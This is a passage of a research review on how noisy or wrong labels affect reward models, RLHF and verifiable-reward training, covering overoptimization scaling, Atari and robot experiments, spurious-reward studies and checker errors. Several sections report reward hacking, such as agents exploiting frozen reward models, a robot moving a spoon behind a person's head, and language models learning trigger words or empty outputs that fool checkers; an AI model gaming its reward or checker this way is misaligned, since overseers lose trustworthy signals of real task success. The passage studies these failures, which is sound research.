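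Their rescaling of the proxy scores, described earlier, makes the first interpretation doubtful. In the normal model, it shrinks the scores at least as much as dividing by 1 + v would, which is enough to remove the overstatement. Any overstatement that remains in their curves probably comes from proxies becoming less accurate as the answers change.

Individual results also vary a lot around the averages. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its pick from 100 answers was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score, but a gold score of −0.34. Its pick from 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for "A sponge", the riddle's usual answer, so the gold model isn't the true reward either.

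The labels behind these curves contained no noise, because the answer the gold model scored higher was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, but they say only that the results were noisier. The falls in gold reward therefore came from proxies that were too small or had too little data, so overoptimization can occur without any wrong labels. The experiments don't show whether wrong labels would lower α, raise β or do both.

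Random flips act partly like a loss of labels, so their results for dataset size may hint at the effect of noise. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though α and β followed no clear formula. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved results, while training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

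Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this is also true of proxies trained on noisy labels, a developer could estimate the damage from noise by measuring a proxy's loss on a small set of verified labels.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies it in methods such as DPO. Aouad and colleagues describe the same rise and fall in these methods.

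### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues ask how the best achievable gain depends on both the KL divergence and the number of labels. In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting model chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. A developer has labels for M pairs and can move the model by at most K nats. The average gain in true reward is then at most

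σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof consists of two separate bounds. For the KL bound, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this expression, giving σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable for a given prompt. Even a developer who knew the exact rewards of these responses could only pick the best one, and the best of 2pM normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

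Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000. The data limit is then 3.9. With a KL budget of 4 nats, the KL limit is 2.8, so more labels would not raise the upper limit. Above 7.6 nats, the data limit is the lower one, so a larger budget would not help.

Label noise doesn't appear in this upper limit. It affects a second result, which says how much gain is achievable for some choice of comparisons, starting model and proxy. That gain is at least

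c × σ √(min(K, ln(p√(2M))))

With perfect labels, c is a fixed constant. With Bradley-Terry noise, c depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of true rewards, but not on K or M. Noise can therefore lower the guaranteed gain without changing how that gain grows with the budget and the amount of data.

To prove this, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses, compare every pair of them once and score each response by its share of wins. M = 300,000 comparisons would cover about 775 responses, each compared 774 times, so most of the noise averages out. As the data and the KL budget grow without limit, the share of the gain lost to noise becomes negligible.

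That limit is far beyond practical dataset sizes. If the noise scale, which divides reward differences in the Bradley-Terry formula, equals the standard deviation of the true rewards, the proof's bound on the loss from noise drops below one standard deviation only after roughly 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The real loss could be far smaller, but the theory doesn't show that it is small for any dataset people could collect. Most preference datasets are also very different from the one in the proof, because they compare each answer only once.

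The theory also doesn't model overoptimization. Its proxy is the average true reward of each response given the labels, so for any model the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward. The proxy therefore doesn't overstate the true reward on average, and extra optimization makes the true reward level off instead of fall. The theory describes the unavoidable part of the lost reward and leaves out the damage from a reward model that is systematically wrong.

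### The same curve with a third of the labels changed

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up and had their gold model label all 300,000 pairs. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They repeated the analysis with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same sampled answers, and got similar fits.

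For the noisy version, they drew each label at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The model, the order of the comparisons and the test answers stayed the same. The table gives the share of variation (R²) in peak gold reward that each formula explained under best-of-N.

| Proxy size and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
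|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The curve kept its form when the labels were noisy. With or without noise, peak reward grew far more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker, especially with noise, where the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The two are hard to distinguish here because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6. The paper's abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but these are for noiseless labels. The noisy fits range from about 95% to 96%.

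A good fit doesn't show that the noise was harmless, because each fit has its own intercept and slope. The noisy curve could be much lower than the clean one and still have the same form. Aouad and colleagues plot the peaks for both kinds of label but don't report how much the noise lowered peak reward, which is what a developer would most want to know.

The upper limit allows a rough guess at the effect of noise. If ten noisy labels are as informative as one clean label, noise lowers √(ln M) by 10% at 300,000 comparisons (from 3.55 to 3.21) and by 20% at 600 comparisons (from 2.53 to 2.02), ignoring p and the factor of 2 inside the logarithm. On this estimate, independent noise has little effect when the dataset is large.

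The experiment covers only this favourable kind of noise: errors were independent and fell mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. The gold model supplied all the preferences, with no human labels. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed toward low values rather than normally distributed, so the best answers stood out less than the theory assumes.

### Setting the KL budget

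The two upper limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM). A smaller KL budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one can't raise the limit and, with a real reward model, risks lowering the intended reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The budget therefore grows slowly, by only 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons increases tenfold and by 0.7 when it doubles. For best-of-N, where the KL divergence is close to ln N − 1, this means N should increase roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If choosing the best of 100 answers was right with 10,000 comparisons, choosing the best of 1,000 would be right with 100,000. By the same reasoning, random noise that makes each label a tenth as informative would reduce the budget by 2.3 nats.

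The rule can't give the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A developer would have to find the peak once, using expert judgements or another substitute for the true reward, and then adjust from there. The support for the rule is also indirect, because the fits by Aouad and colleagues describe how high the peak was, not the KL divergence at which it occurred.

A KL divergence budget found with best-of-N doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same effect. Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

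The rule fails if annotators share a mistake or read an instruction differently from the person who wrote it. In Gans's example, a thousand times as many comparisons would justify almost 7 more nats of optimization under the rule. But if the same annotators supplied them and kept favouring the spurious feature, the true reward would still peak at 0.6 nats.

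## Testing the effect where the true reward is known: games, robots and checkable answers

Experimenters who use games, simulated robots or mathematics problems can score the result with a known true reward instead of a second learned model. They can also flip a chosen share of the labels and measure how much the true reward falls.

### Wrong labels in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine games without seeing the score. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. The agent trained on the model's reward while the annotator continued to compare clips. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that picked the clip with more points, and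 in a few it was a person.

The researchers also made the program mislabel pairs at several rates. Their human annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs. At error rates in that range, the program's mistakes did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Two details of the training may have made it unusually tolerant of mistakes. The researchers designed the reward model's loss for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, which has the same effect as flipping 5% of the labels. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread every 100,000 steps, which undoes any shrinkage that is the same for all pairs.

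In Montezuma's Revenge, points are rare, so most pairs of short clips are tied and few labels carry information about the goal. If 2% of clips contain a reward, about 270 of 6,800 random pairs have a clear winner. A 10% error rate reverses only about 27 of those labels. But if the annotator also declares a winner in 10% of the ties, this adds about 650 false preferences, more than twice the number of real ones.

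Besides making mistakes, the human annotators sometimes judged play by criteria other than the game score. Agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on simulated labels in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most of the other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. These labels contradict the game score but reflect what the annotator wanted, so they are more like a different reading of the instructions than a mistake.

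People also labeled clips only about every six hours, while the program supplied labels after every round of training, and each human result came from a single run. Comparing human with simulated labels therefore can't isolate the effect of mistakes. Simulated mislabeling isolates that effect, which accounts for only part of the poor human results.

A large gap between learned and true reward also appeared when no mistakes were added to the feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When annotators kept labelling new play, they could mark each exploit as bad soon after it appeared. The researchers then saw no lasting exploitation, but they still saw temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose,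 especially with noisy labels.

### Annotators who slip, guess, tie and skip

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of simulated annotator on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Each annotator differed from a perfect one in a single way.

| Annotator | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Mistake | Reverses a random 10% of those choices |
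| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Skip | Discards the pair when both totals are low |
| Myopic | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next |

Lee and colleagues trained agents with two methods and divided each agent's true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two annotators that can give wrong labels. They draw no conclusion about Myopic, which puts more than half of the weight on the last seven steps of a 50-step segment.

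On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, Equal and Skip led to better results than Oracle. This is probably because Oracle gives the same label whether one segment is slightly better or far better. Even though the label is correct, the Bradley-Terry loss then pushes the scores of two nearly equal segments apart, whereas a tie label keeps them close.

So indifference did no harm when annotators could report it. *B-Pref* does not include annotators who have no preference but must choose anyway, and such forced choices can teach a reward model to favour longer or more confident answers.

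Stoc's errors would average out with enough labels, but the walking robots learned from at most 2,000 comparisons. How often Stoc errs also depends on the units of the reward, so the benchmark can't show whether random flips do more harm than the same number of errors on close pairs.

### Noise that improves the fit to the training data

In *B-Pref* and the Atari study, agents got new labels as they trained. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used fixed datasets of 780 to 52,326 comparisons. They first tried perfect labels. The results with the largest dataset were:

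| Simulated robot task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved in that direction and kept rising after it passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. This robot scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward, while a robot trained on the true reward scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true one.

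The researchers then added four kinds of noise, similar to Stoc, Mistake, Skip and Myopic. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots performed much worse, even with Bradley-Terry noise or skipped pairs, where the reward model was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry annotator had mislabeled less than 3% of the pairs.

The harm from skipping conflicts with the results of *B-Pref*, possibly because skipping removes comparisons between two bad attempts. An agent that keeps getting new labels can recover, because annotators will see the bad behaviour again if it becomes common, but a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset never receives those later labels.

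Noise did more damage when the reward model was also given irrelevant features, such as the robot's joint angles, which a flexible model can use to fit wrong labels. In the feeding task, noise raised the estimated divergence between the reward model's training data and the trained robot's behaviour from 4.7 to 13.2 with irrelevant features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. (Because this divergence is measured from the training data, it isn't comparable with the optimization budgets discussed earlier.) But in the reaching task with the largest dataset, the divergence fell slightly with noise, from 7.4 to 6.7.

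Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task, using a distance based on Pearson correlation.

| States and actions used for the comparison | Distance, perfect labels | Distance, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the reward model's training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Those reached by optimization | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward on the training data but was further from it on the data reached by optimization. Someone who checked the reward models only before optimization would have chosen the wrong one. The differences are small, though, and the values are averages over only three runs. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation, so all four values correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

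Robots also appeared to do worse when trained on a larger amount of noisy data, although the share of wrong labels barely changed (2.7% in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the largest). The evidence that noise caused this is weak, so the result does little to challenge the rule that more labels average out random errors. In the reaching task, the same increase in data lowered the true reward from −11.9 to −42.7 even with perfect labels. The researchers had tuned the training settings on the medium dataset only. The 52,326 comparisons were all pairs of the same 324 recorded attempts, so the extra labels added little information about behaviour that might appear later in optimization.

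### Replacing the annotator with an answer key

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks a language model's answer against a key or runs its code through tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training uses this output directly as the proxy reward, without a learned reward model. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

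An error in an answer key affects training differently from an error in a comparison. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. The model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, makes the same mistake and answers 15 in another 30%, and gives scattered wrong answers in the rest. The average advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, are:

| Error | Answer 12 (correct) | Answer 15 | Other wrong answers |
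|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| The checker flips a random 20% of its verdicts | +0.36 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| The checker reverses every verdict on this question | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| The key says 15 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| The key says 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random verdict errors shrink the signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general rule. If the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate a and rejects correct ones at a rate b, the signal shrinks by the factor

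J = 1 − a − b

When both rates equal e, this is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for random flips in comparisons. The checker also judges new answers every time the model practises a question, so independent errors can average out.

A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, and its effect depends on how often the model already gives the answer in the key. A key of 700 has no effect on a model that never answers 700, but a key of 15 rewards the model's most common mistake. If 40% of questions had keys that rewarded the most common mistake, and all questions resembled this one, training would still favour the correct answer on balance (0.6 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24), but it would also slightly favour that mistake (0.4 × 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.04).

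Wrong answer keys also differ from random reward flips at high error rates. When half of the questions have wrong keys, the other half are still graded correctly. Even if every key is wrong, only the wrong answers that match a key are rewarded, whereas flipping every reward would reward all wrong answers.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Several results in 2025 suggested that errors in these rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards of very different quality and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

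| Reward given for | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But the effect depended on the model, and random or incorrect rewards did not work for Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

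Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and reached 75.9% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula for J predicts. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

The random-reward result needs a different explanation, because a random reward contains no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much each update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20% in either direction, for example, then once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping removes any further push upward but still allows a push downward. A word with a probability of 0.1 can reach that limit, but a word with a probability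 of 0.9 can't, because its probability can rise by at most 11%. Random rewards therefore tend to make common choices more common, which improves accuracy if the model's usual way of solving problems is already good.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues more cautiously that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Less variety can also mean settling on a poor solution. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt also matters. When a version of OLMo 2 received random strings instead of questions, training with random rewards had very different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The researchers think random updates can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

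Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning at all. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) argues that the model had already seen MATH-500 problems. On newly generated calculation problems, the same Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed quickly with inverted ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', because those scores differ from the ones in official releases or standardized evaluations. If a starting score is too low because the model formats its answers badly, fixing the format will look like a gain in reasoning. The 13.8-point gain from the format reward is consistent with this explanation.

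### Removing the correct answers from the "wrong" ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a simpler problem with the incorrect-answer result by checking the labels. Shao and colleagues had used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the key, but 8 of the 20 answers in Zhu and Kang's first sample were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to match the same answer written in another form.

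To clean the dataset, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. They then checked 100 cases by hand and found no errors by the judge. A wrong answer from GPT-5 Pro could remove a usable problem but could not put a correct label back.

They then trained the same model on different mixtures of correct and incorrect keys. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with all-correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With only wrong keys, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 9.0 points, compared with 5.0 in the original study, and the model did no better than one rewarded only for its format. Accuracy declined steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, with no sudden change at 50%.

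The model trained on wrong answer keys had an average training reward 149% higher than the model trained on correct keys, but lower accuracy. Because the wrong keys came from the same model's earlier mistakes, it could match them easily by repeating those mistakes. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. With one attempt per problem, it still solved slightly more problems than before training, but with several attempts it solved fewer.

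In the 600-step runs trained with only wrong answer keys, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined. The amount of accuracy lost may therefore depend partly on when training stops, as in other cases of overoptimization.

Random integers used as keys did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This seems to conflict with the example of a key of 700, which had no effect. One possible explanation is that the model occasionally guesses the number. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.9, which pushes the model strongly toward an arbitrary guess. Rare matches could therefore do damage even though most groups provide no signal.

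Zhu and Kang tested five algorithms proposed by others to correct bias or stabilize training. With half the keys wrong, none improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points across all the tests, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. One of them, PGFC, is designed for noisy rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. It corrects for errors that occur at random among right answers and among wrong ones, but the wrong keys consistently rewarded particular mistakes, which a single noise rate doesn't identify.

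They also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should return the answer. The researchers corrected 372 of a random 600 examples (62%), then trained five larger models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original version. The test set had been corrected independently, so errors in it are unlikely to explain the difference. PGFC did not reliably help here either. The errors often came from ambiguous questions, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing unclear instructions.

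These results are strong evidence against the claim that training tolerates entirely wrong answer keys. They don't explain the gains from random rewards, because those rewards used no key that could leak a correct answer. They also don't overturn the results of Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang object that those experiments used random noise, while real checkers usually give the same verdict every time. But Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions, so the noise was not independent across answers. The more important difference is that reversing a question rewards all wrong answers equally, while Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded the mistakes the model was most likely to make.

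"Destructive" is also a strong word for the lower end of the range, where the loss was a modest 1.5 points at 10% noise. The database examples had a noise rate of 62%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accounting for the type of error resolves most of the apparent conflict in this literature.

### When the model produces its own key

A model can also create wrong keys during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used a model's most common answer to each question as the key. Performance improved at first, then collapsed. The share of correct keys kept falling before the collapse, because each wrong key made the same mistake more common and so more likely to become the next key. Leaving out the questions with wrong keys stabilized training. The gain of 27.1 points that Shao and colleagues found with the same kind of key may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

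### Checkers that make mistakes

Even with a perfect answer key, a checker can make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on how it works. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected forms. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Repairing such errors raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in one study. Language models used as checkers more often accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, one such model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which gives J = 0.50.

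Errors on individual answers can do more harm than errors on whole groups. One study in the survey found that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This may be because GRPO compares answers within each group. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, reversing every verdict still leaves them equal, so the group has no effect on training. Reversing one verdict gives that answer a large negative advantage. At a 10% error rate, more than 80% of such groups would contain at least one correct answer marked wrong.

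The most damaging errors are those a model can learn to cause. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, whereas a correct checker produced 85.6%. When the checker accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When such a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the model produced it before training.

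Similar failures have occurred with ordinary checkers. In one case, a language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that began as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Wrongly accepted answers don't always make the trained model worse. In one study of programming tasks, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Accuracy presumably changed so little because the model had not learned to write the kinds of wrong programs that the tests let through.

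## Testing the effect in language models with a gold reward model

Most of what chat assistants write can't be checked against a game score or answer key. To test the effect of noisy feedback on open-ended text, researchers use a gold reward model in place of the true reward, add errors to its labels, and measure how much gold reward a language model gains from training on the noisy labels.

### Running a noise-injection experiment

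The experimenter first chooses the gold model, which is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates how human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture. Some experimenters instead use a reward model of the same size as the proxies, trained on the original labels. A low gold score then shows only that noise moved the result away from what the original labels would have produced. It cannot reveal flaws that every model learned from those labels.

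The gold model then labels pairs of answers. Some experimenters skip this step and flip existing human labels, which already contain an unknown share of mistakes. If a fraction b of the labels were wrong beforehand and a random fraction e are flipped, the total noise rate t follows from

1 − 2t = (1 − 2b)(1 − 2e)

If b is 25%, the condition labeled "0% noise" actually has 25% noise, and the one labeled "30% noise" has 40%. HH-RLHF is a common dataset for such experiments, and Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that 50 new participants agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time.

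The experimenter next corrupts the labels, and the main risk here is misreading the noise percentage. Replacing a label with a random one leaves it correct half the time, so "50% random labels" means a flip rate of only 25%. The experimenter also chooses which pairs receive the errors, and this choice can matter more than the number of errors.

The experimenter should train the proxy with the same number of labels and training passes in every condition. Settings tuned on clean labels can put the noisy conditions at a disadvantage. A fixed KL penalty can do the same, because randomly flipped labels shrink the learned reward differences.

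Experimenters also need to test the proxy at several strengths of optimization, because noise can look harmless if they test only under weak optimization. Suppose that noise doubles β from 0.25 to 0.5 in the best-of-N formula fitted by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with α at 1. At a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, the doubling lowers the gain in gold reward only from 0.44 to 0.38, but at 4 nats it lowers the gain from 1 to 0.

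Finally, the gold model scores the results, either as an average reward or as a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which it scores the trained model's answer higher than a reference answer. A win rate ignores how much better the answer is. It also can't exceed 100%, so it may hide the damage from noisy feedback when training on clean feedback gives a win rate close to that limit.

### Win rates at different noise rates

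Gao, Alon and Metzler ran this experiment on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and replying helpfully in dialogues from Anthropic's data. The language model was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters. For each task, they trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on the human preference data. T5-Large generated eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They then trained T5-Large with DPO on labels for these pairs and measured its win rate against the starting model on held-out prompts, repeating each setting 5 to 10 times.

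The researchers compared three kinds of noise. *Random* noise flips each label with a fixed probability. *Stochastic* noise draws the label from Bradley-Terry probabilities, with a temperature that controls how often the worse answer is preferred. *Gaussian* noise adds normally distributed errors to the gold scores, and the answer with the higher total is labeled as preferred. They adjusted each kind to give noise rates from 5% to 50%.

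Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the win rate was still above one half on both tasks, so training was better than no training. The win rate fell below one half at 50% noise, where the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

At the same rate, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in the harm they did, and Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. Their experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. The stochastic and Gaussian versions are almost the same, because a logistic curve and a cumulative normal curve have nearly the same shape. At every noise rate below 50%, on both tasks, the Gaussian setting was between 1.6 and 1.8 times the stochastic one, as it would be if the two curves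 coincided. The experiment therefore in effect compared errors on any pair with errors mostly on close pairs. None of the three annotators had a habit that a model could learn from the text, such as preferring long answers.

The temperatures also indicate roughly how much noise to expect from ordinary judgement. If the gold model's scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, a temperature of 1 reproduces its probabilities. That temperature lies between the settings for 20% and 25% noise in summarization, and just below the setting for 30% in dialogue. The noise from annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly would therefore fall on the flatter part of the curve.

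### Two explanations for the steeper loss

The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule gives a curve of about the right shape, though this comparison is an inference that Gao, Alon and Metzler do not make. Raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 10% divides the number of effective labels by 1.6, while raising it from 30% to 40% divides it by 4. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of effective labels, roughly as peak reward did in the tests by Aouad and colleagues, the second increase should lower performance about three times as much as the first.

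Shrinkage alone could produce a similar curve, even with unlimited labels. Under DPO, when labels are flipped at a rate e, training can raise the odds of the better answer by a factor of at most ((1 − e)/e)^(1/λ) relative to the starting model, where λ is the penalty weight. Gao, Alon and Metzler set λ to 0.5. The table below shows the result for a prompt with two equally likely answers, one of which every annotator would prefer if no labels were flipped.

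| Flip rate | Better answer after training, unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 45% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

The share of better answers falls by 5 percentage points between flip rates of 10% and 20%, and by 19 points between 40% and 50%. In this example, the model has learned the correct order perfectly but hasn't moved far enough from its starting point. A developer could fix that with a smaller penalty, but lost information would be harder to replace. The published curves compare models trained with the same penalty weight, not at the same KL divergence, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from too little movement and how much from lost information.

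### Reward models that seem unaffected

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, seem to contradict these results. They flipped labels in four public datasets and used the data to train reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant", because accuracy on test pairs hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table gives the accuracy with 30% flips as a percentage of the best accuracy reached.

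| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model whose accuracy drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 35% of its advantage over guessing. If the 7-billion-parameter base model had started at 70% on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9% of that accuracy would mean falling to about 55% and losing about three quarters of its advantage.

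Even so, most of the drops are modest, and Shen and colleagues found out why by looking at the predicted probabilities. As the flip rate rose, the probability that a reward model gave to the better answer moved toward 50% but usually stayed above it. Random flips should have this effect, since they shrink reward differences without reversing them. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so the shrinkage alone doesn't lower it.

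Calibration error, the average difference between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted outcomes occur, even improved. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons, it fell from 0.183 with no added noise to 0.086 with 30% flips. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its choices but right only 72% of the time, an error of 0.18. If noise lowers its confidence to 62% and its accuracy to 70%, the error falls to 0.08, although the model now chooses worse. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that gives every pair a 50% probability would have no calibration error.

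Wu's experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its preferences change. He trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels flipped. At a 10% flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, yet the preferred answer changed on 11% of pairs. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with about 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels didn't cause every change.

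The average score difference between the better and worse answer halved at a flip rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. With unlimited labels per pair, it should halve by 25% at the latest. The larger model exceeded that limit, but the formula describes a reward model that averages over many labels for each pair, not one trained on a single label per pair.

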